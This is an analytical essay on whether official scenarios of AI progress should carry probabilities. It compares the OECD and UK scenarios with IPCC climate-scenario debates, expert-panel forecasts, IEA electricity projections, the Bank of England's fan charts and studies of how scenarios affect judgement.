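The OECD's nine experts expected AI in 2030 to fit the two middle scenarios, but an official who reads that still cannot tell whether a stall has a 2% or a 40% chance. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities and say it is difficult to "accurately forecast or assign likelihoods" to their scenarios. GO-Science puts estimates of likelihood "outside the scope" of its report.

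Both documents still contain some weighting. If the experts' expectations were medians, each expert gave a stall at most a 50% chance and acceleration at most a 50% chance. This is a loose constraint, since an expert could still have given 45% to each of those and only 10% to the two middle scenarios combined. GO-Science chose not to publish a ranking, but readers can infer part of one from its key findings, which use "likely" and "expected". It expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, which counts against Open Frontier, the scenario in which downloadable models come close to the best closed ones.

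### The climate scenarios of 2000

Climate scientists had the same argument a quarter of a century earlier. In 2000 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions to 2100, produced with six computer models. According to *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004), the scenarios' developers argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the 40, and that the full range best described the uncertainty.

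That range was very wide. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a 2007 review from the US Climate Change Science Program, reports that the developers highlighted six scenarios, with emissions in 2100 of about 30 billion tonnes of carbon in one and 5.2 billion in another. The developers called the six "equally sound" but said this did not mean they were equally likely.

The climatologist Schneider (2001) soon objected, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*) that combating global warming requires a prior assessment of how likely it is. The IPCC (2007) later summarised this side's argument that if experts don't assign probabilities to outcomes, decision-makers will do so themselves, without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases.

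Two months after Schneider's article, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. The two sides disagreed over whether the probability of an outcome would mean anything when experts dispute how the whole system works. Studying every outcome is compatible with Schneider's position, because a researcher can do that and then say how likely each one is.

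In 2008 Morgan and Keith raised a different criticism of the scenarios. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it, and Morgan and Keith were concerned that a detailed storyline can distort this judgement. They proposed scenarios that cover a region of possible outcomes instead of a single path. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013) explains that a single exact path has zero probability, just as nobody is exactly 1.7 metres tall to infinitely many decimal places, but a region around a path can have a nonzero probability. The center considers the zero probability of an exact path the only strictly correct argument against giving the IPCC's scenarios probabilities, and believes that the scenarios' developers never made it.

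The OECD's software projections would be easy to convert into regions. At 80% success, the projected time horizons for June 2030 are 52 minutes, 12 hours, 135 hours and about 47,000 hours. Boundaries at the geometric midpoints between adjacent horizons give four regions: under 3 hours, 3 to 40 hours, 40 to 2,500 hours, and over 2,500 hours. Every outcome falls into exactly one region, including the late plateau that the OECD left out, so experts could divide 100% probability among the four.

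The UK's scenarios are much harder to convert because they overlap and differ in six ways. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) describes a method for such cases from Battelle, an American research institute. Its analysts listed up to 24 factors with two to four outcomes each, gave every outcome a starting probability, and judged how each outcome would affect the others. Software then adjusted the probabilities and counted how often each combination of outcomes arose. With 24 factors and three outcomes each, the analysts would need to estimate almost 5,000 effects. Six factors with two outcomes each would require only 120 estimates, which is feasible, but each would be a matter of opinion.

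*Global-Change Scenarios* concludes that the case for probabilities is strongest when a set of scenarios mainly projects one quantity, and weakest when the set is complex and has a large narrative element. By that standard, the OECD has less reason than GO-Science to omit probabilities. GO-Science could give probabilities for its three capability trajectories but not for its five stories.

### Arguments for leaving probabilities out

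The main argument against attaching probabilities to scenarios is that the numbers would be arbitrary. Lempert and colleagues use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its inputs are or how to value the results. GO-Science applies the term to AI and adds that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues also warn that decision-makers find experts most credible when the experts' probabilities suit the decision-makers' own values and priorities. For example, a minister who has promised an AI boom could easily find an expert who thinks one is likely.

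The usual reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that weaker knowledge calls for a wider spread of probability, not for leaving probabilities out. *Global-Change Scenarios* makes this reply but leaves open whether a very wide spread would be useful. It also notes that forecasters routinely give probabilities for population and economic growth, but do not do so, or not well, for technological innovation. AI capability belongs with innovation, although, unusually, researchers have measured its growth rate back to 2019. The charge is therefore strong against a probability that someone will invent a better training method by 2028, but weaker against a probability that the time horizon will pass 40 hours by 2030.

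A second worry is false precision. Lempert and colleagues use the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's phrase "misplaced concreteness" for the tendency to treat any probability distribution as a true indicator of what will happen. Millett reports that the Shell planner Wack called probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". Millett's experience is the opposite, because people who have to give a number also have to explain it, and an expert who says 20% can expect to be asked what would raise it to 40%.

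There is good evidence that stated probabilities are often too confident. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making summarises laboratory studies in which people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time but missed it between 5% and 50% of the time. This is a reason to widen experts' ranges before using them, but a poor reason to prefer unweighted scenarios. The people who write those scenarios are prone to the same overconfidence and provide no numbers to correct.

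Publishing a probability could also make it wrong. If an official report gave mass unemployment a 30% chance, ministers might act to prevent it and so lower the chance. *Global-Change Scenarios* answers that this matters only if the probabilities strongly influence their readers and the readers strongly influence the outcome. A British health minister has almost no influence over how capable AI becomes, while the US government has much more because it can restrict the supply of chips. GO-Science's scenarios avoid most of the problem because they assume no new UK policy, and any probability given to them would be conditional on that assumption.

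Many scenario planners fear that if scenarios carry probabilities, readers will prepare only for the most likely one, when an unlikely one may be the most dangerous. But health and safety regulators and national security officials routinely focus on risks they put at much less than 1%, because they consider the possible damage as well as the probability. An assessment that gave a take-off a 5% chance could likewise describe the possible harm beside the number.

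Some assessors think that readers should judge likelihood for themselves. *Global-Change Scenarios* accepts that the IPCC's silence on likelihood was consistent with its mandate to assess without reaching policy conclusions, and the *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations either. But assessors can give a probability without recommending a policy, since two ministers who both accept a 10% chance of acceleration can rightly make different decisions if they face different consequences. The argument for leaving the judgement to readers is strongest when the readers are few and know the subject well. It is weaker for GO-Science, which wrote its scenarios for every department and consulted experts who know more about AI than most policy officials do.

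Disagreement is probably the biggest practical obstacle to assigning probabilities. The planners whose views Millett summarises say that teams can agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how probable they are. A chair who has to seek consensus among advisers from more than 30 countries and organisations will find it much easier to publish four scenarios without probabilities than with them.

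### The probability that a decision implies

A department that refuses to state a probability still makes choices that depend on one. Suppose a health department can spend £30 million on protecting hospitals against cyberattacks by AI. It expects unprotected hospitals to lose £600 million if AI progress accelerates, and nothing otherwise. If it buys the protection, it pays £30 million whatever happens. If it doesn't, its expected loss is £600 million multiplied by *p*, the probability of acceleration. Preparing is cheaper on average if

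*p* > *C* / *L*

where *C* is the cost of preparing and *L* is the loss that preparing would prevent. The threshold is 30/600, or 5%. A department that knows these figures and declines to spend the money is acting as if acceleration had a chance of less than 5%. If the protection would stop only 40% of the damage, it would prevent a loss of £240 million, and the threshold would rise to 12.5%.

Comparing thresholds can also reveal when departments contradict one another. Suppose the health department buys the protection, which implies a probability above 5%, while a benefits agency refuses to spend £6 million on spare capacity that would prevent a £300 million loss in the same scenario. The agency's threshold is 2%, so its refusal implies a probability below that. GO-Science hopes its scenarios will serve as a shared baseline and make long-term planning consistent across government, but departments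 can use the same scenarios and still plan on incompatible probabilities without noticing, unless someone writes the numbers down.

This reasoning assumes that departments try to minimise their expected costs. A department might instead guard against the worst case or use another method that needs no probabilities, or it might have no money left. A decision also shows only whether the implied probability is above or below the threshold.

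Even people who distrust consensus probabilities can use thresholds. Lempert and colleagues start with a policy that performs well across many futures, then work out how likely large climate damage and high climate variability would have to be for a different policy to be better. The decision-maker has to judge only whether the true chance is above or below that level. If the threshold for protecting hospitals is 5%, officials don't need to settle whether acceleration has a 20% or a 30% chance.

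### How users fill the gap

When scenarios carry no probabilities, readers who need them make up their own. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, many users of the IPCC's emissions scenarios judged likelihood by counting scenarios or by assuming that every value in the range was equally likely. Most later analyses used only two or three of the 40 scenarios, which in effect gave the rest no weight.

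Readers who treat all scenarios as equally likely will get probabilities that depend on how the writers happened to divide up the future. They will give the fastest AI progress a 25% chance using the OECD's four scenarios, 20% using the UK's five, and 33% using the UK's three capability trajectories, though the writers intended none of these figures.

Other users favour particular scenarios. In Millett's experience of more than 100 scenario projects, teams and executives prefer the scenarios they find most interesting, which typically reflect wishful thinking and their organisation's biases. Millett ran a company that sold scenario work with probabilities, so this testimony is informed but not impartial. The Department of Health and Social Care's use of the UK's first set fits this pattern. It kept the three scenarios with the most capable AI, in effect giving the other two a probability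 of zero.

An extreme scenario without a stated likelihood is especially easy to misuse. In 2002 a Pentagon planning office commissioned a scenario of abrupt climate change in which parts of the world cooled sharply by 2020 and 400 million people migrated. The consultants who wrote it acknowledged that it pushed the boundaries of plausibility, but did not suggest how likely it was. *Global-Change Scenarios* describes how a London newspaper then used it to criticise the US refusal to join the Kyoto Protocol. The Pentagon office had to explain that the document was a speculative study, not US policy.

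Scenarios without probabilities are also hard to judge against later results. Within months of publication, the best software time horizon was above all four of the OECD's curves. If the OECD had divided 100% among its scenarios and an "other" category, readers could have seen whether it had considered this result unlikely. One such result would still be little evidence of its judgement, and a body that publishes one set of weights every few years would need decades to build a useful record. To build one sooner, it would also have to give probabilities for values a few months ahead.

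### The dispute over the highest emissions pathway

The IPCC's later emissions pathways also came without probabilities. In the highest, RCP8.5, coal use would roughly quintuple by 2100. Many researchers used it as "business as usual", the expected outcome without new climate policy. In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) called this use misleading and asked researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome.

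*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) defended the pathway, reporting that it agreed with total historical emissions to within 1% and was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. The historical agreement is weak evidence for the pathway's later decades, because pathways that end far apart can look much alike in their early years. The OECD's four AI curves, for example, coincide until the first doubling. The mid-century match is more relevant to planners who look only 20 or 30 years ahead, but it doesn't show that coal use will keep growing until 2100.

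*Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that climate scientists dropped the scenario in 2026 as "implausible". That is a judgement of likelihood, which the IPCC's scenario developers had declined to make in 2000. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) describes the replacement design, which gives each group of scenarios a purpose. High scenarios explore extreme risks, medium ones start from current policy, and low ones match international agreements. A researcher who wants a baseline without new policy no longer has to guess which scenario to use.

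The change did not end the dispute. In May President Donald Trump declared "good riddance" to RCP8.5 and made claims about it and the IPCC that *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) identified as false. At the start of September, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) presented the new set as a way to explore future climate change. Three weeks later, a newspaper article by Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells called the new scenarios "forecasts". In *Fool Us Once*, Pielke (2026) objected to that word and accused the two of using the new set to smuggle RCP8.5 back into the debate. Pielke is right about the word, but the accusation is harder to judge. If the designers had given the new high scenarios a probability, both sides would at least have a definite claim to dispute.

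The history of RCP8.5 supports Schneider's prediction that users would supply their own weights, but it can't show that official probabilities would have prevented the misuse. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making points out that users of forecasts often drop the cautionary language, and they might have dropped a probability too. Still, a low probability, published early and revised as evidence came in, would have made it harder to call the worst case "business as usual".

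### Between exact probabilities and none

Assessors can indicate how likely scenarios are without giving each one a single number. The IPCC's 2007 definitions include probabilities that are qualitative, imprecise or conditional on stated assumptions.

The simplest step is to rank the scenarios by likelihood. If they cannot overlap, the second most likely has a probability of at most 50%, the third at most 33% and the fourth at most 25%, because each scenario ranked above it must be at least as likely. If acceleration ranked last of four, a £120 million programme to prevent a £300 million loss would not be justified, since that requires a probability of at least 40%. The ranking would not settle whether to protect the hospitals, because the threshold for that is 5% and the probability could be above or below it.

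A range of probabilities settles more decisions. Suppose experts agree only that the chance of acceleration is between 8% and 30%. Protecting the hospitals is worthwhile at both ends of that range, and the £120 million programme is not worthwhile at either. The range leaves a decision open only when the threshold falls inside it, as with the weaker hospital protection, which is worthwhile if the chance of acceleration is above 12.5%. In that case, the department knows that better evidence about acceleration could change its decision.

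The ends of such a range are uncertain, and putting a range around each end would only add another layer of judgement. But an error in them matters only if it moves an end across a threshold. An unweighted scenario gives the reader no more information about likelihood than a range from 0% to 100%, which rules nothing out. Even a wide range is better than that if the experts can defend it.

Conditional probabilities let experts give estimates without having to forecast the things they know least about. Many climate researchers are more comfortable giving probabilities for warming on a given emissions path than for the path itself. AI researchers could estimate how likely AI is to be able to complete month-long software tasks by 2030 if training compute grows fourfold a year, and leave economists to judge whether investors will pay for that growth. A minister still needs both estimates, but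 can get each from people who know the subject.

An official body can also publish probabilities as the views of a named group rather than its own. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) set a precedent by publishing experts' subjective assessments of emissions scenarios. The OECD already names its nine experts, but it did not ask for a probability in any of its eight questions to them.

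If it did ask, it should print all nine answers. Suppose five experts gave acceleration a 5% chance and four gave it 60%. The average is 29%, which none of them believes. That is below the 40% threshold for the £120 million programme, but four of the nine experts' own figures would justify the spending. A minister who saw only the average would not know that the experts disagreed, or that the next step was to find out why.

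## Single figures and weighted scenarios

A minister can ask nine experts why they disagree, but some decisions require a single figure. An engineer who orders a transformer has to choose its size, and a finance ministry has to assume one rate of growth to calculate the single deficit figure it publishes for each year.

### Choosing the number

The best single number depends on how much harm an overestimate or an underestimate would do. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median forecast was 18%, up from about 4% in late 2024. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the share would be 9% or less and a 25% chance that it would be more than 28%.

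Suppose an employer has to buy AI capacity for its staff years ahead. On average, the cheapest amount is the one that has this probability of being enough:

*U* / (*U* + *O*)

where *U* is the cost of having one unit too few and *O* the cost of having one too many. If a shortage costs three times as much as idle capacity, the answer is 75%, and an employer that expects its staff to match the national average should plan for AI to assist 28% of their hours. If idle capacity is the costlier mistake by the same factor, it should plan for 9%. The median suits only an employer for whom the two costs are equal, so a body that publishes a single figure should print at least the quartiles beside it.

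### The International Energy Agency's central case

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, built its April 2025 report *Energy and AI* around a central case, called the Base Case. In it, the world's data centres use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 415 in 2024, and about 1,200 in 2035. The report also includes three alternative cases. Faster adoption of AI raises the 2035 figure to about 1,700, more efficient hardware and software lower it to about 970, and slow adoption combined with supply bottlenecks lowers it to about 700.

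A network company can design for the Base Case and then check which parts of its plan would fail in the other cases. The highest and lowest cases for 2035 are each about 40% from the Base Case. The IEA doesn't say how likely demand is to fall between them, so the range can't be read as a margin of error.

The top of that range is 2.4 times the bottom, whereas the OECD's time horizons for 2030 differ by a factor of more than 50,000. Electricity demand is easier to bound because companies must find sites, order equipment and wait for grid connections before they can use the power. Forecasters have no similar steps on which to base a central case for capability.

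Expert forecasts of data-centre capacity agree closely with the IEA's projections. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of installed capacity by the end of 2030. The IEA put the 2024 level at 36 gigawatts and projected 62 to 108 for 2030. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, expected 86 gigawatts, and members of the public expected 83. This agreement is weak confirmation of the IEA's projections, because the survey used the IEA's definition of these data centres and some respondents may have started from its projections.

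For a finance ministry, the equivalent quantity is productivity. In the survey that the UN panel cites, the median forecast was that AI would add 1.2 percentage points a year to US productivity growth by 2030, or about 1.95 if AI advances rapidly. If a ministry used the first figure as its central case and the second as an alternative, output after five years would be about 4% higher in the alternative. If taxes take 40% of output, revenue would be higher by about 1.5% of national income. That is enough to tempt a government to budget for the faster case, so the ministry should say in advance which figure its spending plans must use.

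### A panel that weights three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest regular effort to quantify AI progress, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel began in June 2025 with 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. They answer five or six questions a month and explain their reasoning. The institute pays them up to $2,000 a year and offers prizes for accuracy. It also asks superforecasters and the public the same questions.

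In the first wave, Murphy and colleagues described three versions of AI in 2030. A capability counts if some AI system has it, with reliability similar to a human professional's and at no greater cost, whether or not anyone uses it.

| AI in 2030 | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | Handles about half of those that take a person 8 hours | Handles almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform it |
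| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions | Rapid but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels fit to publish after normal editing | Novels of prizewinning quality |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher slowly in some modern homes | Do so as fast as most people in any US home | Also fix the plumbing, anywhere in the world |
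| Average expert's weight | 28% | 49% | 23% |

AI still improves under "slow". Murphy and colleagues summarize it as a plateau close to current levels, but AI that handles half of all eight-hour freelance jobs would have been a clear advance on the systems of mid-2025. Officials therefore cannot use the 28% as the probability of the OECD's stall.

The survey asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. The weights are therefore expected vote shares, which can differ from the probability that a scenario wins the vote. For example, a forecaster might see a 10% chance that 90% of the panel chooses "rapid" and a 90% chance that 10% does. Her expected share for "rapid" is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, although she gives it only a 10% chance of winning. The published 23% could differ from the probability of a "rapid" win in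 a similar way.

Asking for the best match has the advantage that every outcome can be assigned to a scenario, including AI that improves faster than the rapid scenario or not at all. But each scenario combines software, art and robots, so if AI outperforms every programmer while robots still struggle in kitchens, panel members will have to decide which matters more. They would already face that problem, because AI is far ahead in mathematics and behind in judgement.

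These defects matter little for some decisions. The middle half of the experts put the chance of the "rapid" scenario between 10% and 30%. A measure that pays for itself above a 5% chance, like the hospital protection described earlier, is therefore worth buying anywhere in that range. The public put the chance at 26%, slightly higher than the experts did, although it expected less progress than they did on most other questions.

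### What the panel expected in 2026

In April and May 2026, the panel again answered a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute did not report new weights for the three scenarios, so the 23% predates this shift.

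The same wave covered METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance of 8 hours by 2030. If 8 hours arrives only at the end of 2030, these forecasts imply an abrupt slowdown, from a doubling about every seven months for the rest of 2026 to a doubling time of more than three years. Such a slowdown is possible, but the experts may have found a date years away harder to judge than the next few months. Superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview before the survey closed, so AI had nearly reached the experts' year-end figure by early May.

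Experts also gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means AI that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on almost all non-physical work, at up to five times the cost. If the panel does agree by then, the experts' median date is 2050. Because that date is conditional, the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

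The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert in the May and June wave expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. A planner can use these figures to turn the weighted scenarios back into a single number. If moderate progress leads to losses halfway between the two, or $58 billion, weights of 28% for slow progress, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid give about $57 billion. Doubling the weight on rapid progress, and shrinking the other two in proportion, raises the result only to $61 billion, so the choice of weights matters little to a police force budgeting for fraud.

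The scenario weights matter much more for catastrophes. The median expert put the chance that AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, a twelvefold difference.

### The forecasts in the safety report

A few pages before its four scenarios, the *International AI Safety Report* gives several numerical forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert expected the best AI model to score 55% on FrontierMath by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030.

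Bengio and colleagues call these problems undergraduate-level, which makes the forecast sound less ambitious than it was. The question covered Tiers 1 to 3 of the benchmark. Murphy and colleagues told respondents that a quarter of the problems suited top undergraduates, half required serious graduate-level background, and the rest needed a specialist.

AI passed both medians within about a year of the survey. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts Fable 5 at 87% on those three tiers. However, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had corrected or removed 42% of all the problems in June 2026, including 128 of the 300 in Tiers 1 to 3, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If all of those errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, no model could have scored above 57% on the old version, and the 75%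 forecast could not have come true. The survey's rules require testing on the original problems if the set changes, so the official result could understate what models can do.

Bengio and colleagues also cite forecasts of a sudden acceleration, from a pilot that METR (2025) ran with the institute. Participants estimated the probability that some two-year period before 2029 would see as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The pilot measured progress in "effective compute", the extra computing power that developers would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's methods. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

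The superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of acceleration from 8% to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Bengio and colleagues report this increase, but not that the experts' estimate rose only from 20% to 20.5%. A forecaster who gives acceleration an 8% chance overall and an 18% chance if the condition holds can consistently give the condition at most a 44% chance, because 0.44 × 18% is already about 8%. The experts may have considered the condition likely anyway, or thought that AI could meet it without transforming research.

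The sample had only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, and METR warns that it did not represent AI experts in general. The median of eight experts' answers is the average of the fourth and fifth, so one or two different recruits could have changed it considerably. The forecasts also set a high bar, because they require progress at three times the earlier pace, while METR's best estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about twice the earlier pace.

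### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to the AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
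| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A low probability for one result proves little, because some unlikely results are expected across many questions. But if forecasters are well calibrated, the probabilities they give to results at least as high as the actual ones should be spread evenly between 0% and 100% over many questions. All four of the superforecasters' figures were about 20% or less. If the questions were independent, the chance of that would be about one in 600. They were not independent, since faster progress in language models could raise all four results together, and if they were perfectly correlated, the chance would be about one in five. The tournament is therefore good evidence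 that forecasters underestimated AI in those years, but the four underestimates are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

The median forecast in a later survey was also too low. In late 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, though 33% was only five of the fifteen problems.

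Forecasters with a different outlook made different errors. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, predicted results for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
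| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts looked only a year ahead, which made them much easier than forecasts for 2030. They were still too low for AI in cybersecurity, much too low for revenue, and too high for software repair. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, also overestimated software repair. It predicted 85% on the same benchmark by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

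Experts and superforecasters have thus mostly underestimated AI benchmark scores, especially in forecasts several years ahead, while people who expect rapid progress have erred in both directions. Experts have also overestimated some technologies. In the 2022 tournament, they expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture about 60 times as much as the machines actually did. A planner has good grounds for adjusting expert forecasts of AI benchmark scores upwards, but much weaker grounds for adjusting forecasts of jobs or public opinion in the same way.

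### When pooling helps

Averaging many forecasts works well when the forecasters' errors cancel. In the 2022 tournament, the group's median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. It still did not beat simply extending the existing trend, partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly.

Errors that everyone shares do not cancel. If each forecaster's error has variance *σ*² and any two forecasters' errors have correlation *ρ*, then

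variance of the average error = *σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of forecasters. With no correlation, the average of 8 people has a typical error 35% as large as one person's, and the average of 339 has one only 5% as large. With a correlation of 0.5, the figures are 75% and 71%. In that case the whole expert panel is about as good as two independent forecasters, and recruiting more people like them would achieve almost nothing.

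Nobody has measured that correlation for AI, but the misses above suggest it is substantial. Recruiting from more professions may not reduce it much. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists and found significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, close to what chance would produce. Differences between individuals account for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, but people can disagree widely and still all forecast too low.

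So far there is no sign that forecasters' accuracy carries over to distant questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views about risks later in the century, so a good record cannot settle whose long-range view should get more weight.

A body that pools forecasts can guard against shared error by comparing the pooled figure with a measured trend and asking the panel to explain the difference. If the 2026 panel had compared its forecast of 8 hours by 2030 with the seven-month trend, it would have had to explain why the trend should break so soon. The body can also publish the pooled distribution along with the median. In the survey of programming problems, a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, so a reader who saw the full distribution would have been less surprised by rapid progress.

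### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England has used central forecasts, stated probabilities and scenarios. From 1996 it published its inflation forecasts as fan charts, in which coloured bands widen around a central path. Its Monetary Policy Committee chose the path, set the width partly from past forecast errors, and tilted the fan if it thought the risks lay more to one side. The committee expected inflation to fall within the fan nine times out of ten, so readers can check the stated coverage against actual inflation.

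In November 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 5% the following April. Inflation was 9% that April and reached 11.1% in October, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices. The Bank commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who found in April 2024 that other central banks and forecasters had made errors of similar size, so averaging their forecasts would have helped little.

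Bernanke recommended dropping the fan charts, which attracted little public attention and, in his view, conveyed little that the Bank could not say more directly. He advised the Bank to emphasize its central forecast less and to publish alternative scenarios beside it. In May 2025 the Bank published two such scenarios, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation.

The Bank was to keep a central forecast, so this advice does not support publishing scenarios alone. The advice addressed a weakness of the fan chart, which showed how far inflation might stray but not why. A household with a mortgage could see from the chart that 6% inflation was possible. Scenarios can also explain whether energy prices or wages would cause it, and how the Bank would react.

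The Bank also has two advantages that AI assessors lack. It sets interest rates, so its scenarios can show what it would do, while the OECD and GO-Science can only describe a future and leave the response to others. It has also made the same forecast every quarter for decades, so it can use its many past errors to judge how wide a range should be. An AI assessor could build a similar record by including in every update forecast ranges, with a stated coverage, for the time horizon six and twelve months ahead. After five years of half-yearly updates, it would have about twenty results.

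## How scenarios and ranges affect readers' judgements

Ranges with a stated coverage are useful only if readers understand them, and scenarios are useful only if they improve readers' thinking. Psychologists and management researchers have tested both formats, though not with forecasts of AI. Most of the participants were students or members of the public, so applying the results to officials requires some caution.

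### Do scenarios reduce overconfidence?

Many planners hope that reading about very different futures will stop people from giving ranges that are too narrow. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker found some support for this. MBA students estimated quantities relevant to a business issue they chose, such as market share, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. The experiment had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just because they thought about the question for longer.

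Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did use a control group, and their result points the other way. They gave 186 students one scenario, two scenarios or none, then asked them to forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate over fifty years. Reading any scenario raised the students' confidence, and two conflicting scenarios didn't lower it compared with one. But these students rated their confidence, whereas Schoemaker looked at the width of ranges. Someone can feel surer of a forecast after reading a coherent story and still allow for more outcomes. Kuhn and Sniezek treated confidence and uncertainty as separate, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect how uncertain the students were.

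Neither result shows whether scenarios make forecasts more accurate. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested this in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*. They showed 68 business students charts of past demand for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week's sales. They had generated every chart from a constant average of 125 units plus random noise, so the best forecast was always 125. One group saw only the charts. The other two also read a best case and a worst case for each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other.

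Students' forecasts missed by an average of 17 units without scenarios, 24 with mild scenarios and 23 with strong ones. The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. In all three groups, students' answers implied a standard deviation of about five or six units in demand, when the true figure was 12.5 for half the products and 25 for the rest. Yet students who had read scenarios rated their usefulness above 4 out of 5 on average. Officials' praise for a scenario exercise is therefore poor evidence that it improved their forecasts.

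*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) had the participants most like a ministry's staff. Company executives, government planners and other specialists judged real proposals for US freight infrastructure over a 30-year horizon. They made recommendations before a workshop, after a morning spent on a single scenario, and after seeing all the scenarios. At an ocean port, 69% of the 285 judgements changed in some way, but average confidence stayed at 81%.

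The transport agencies wanted every expert's advice, so there was no control group, and some of the changes could have come from the day of discussion rather than the scenarios. It is also too early to tell whether 81% confidence was too high, because nobody will know for decades which investments paid off. Still, these four studies give little reason to expect scenarios to reliably correct overconfidence.

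### Detailed stories seem more likely

Schoemaker suggests that scenarios help by using one bias to counter another. People often make the mistake of judging a detailed story to be more likely than one of the events in it (the conjunction fallacy). A planner who has dismissed a take-off in AI capability may therefore give it more weight after reading, step by step, how it could happen. This is an improvement if her estimate rises from 1% to 10% and the evidence supports 10%, but the same story could just as easily raise it to 40%.

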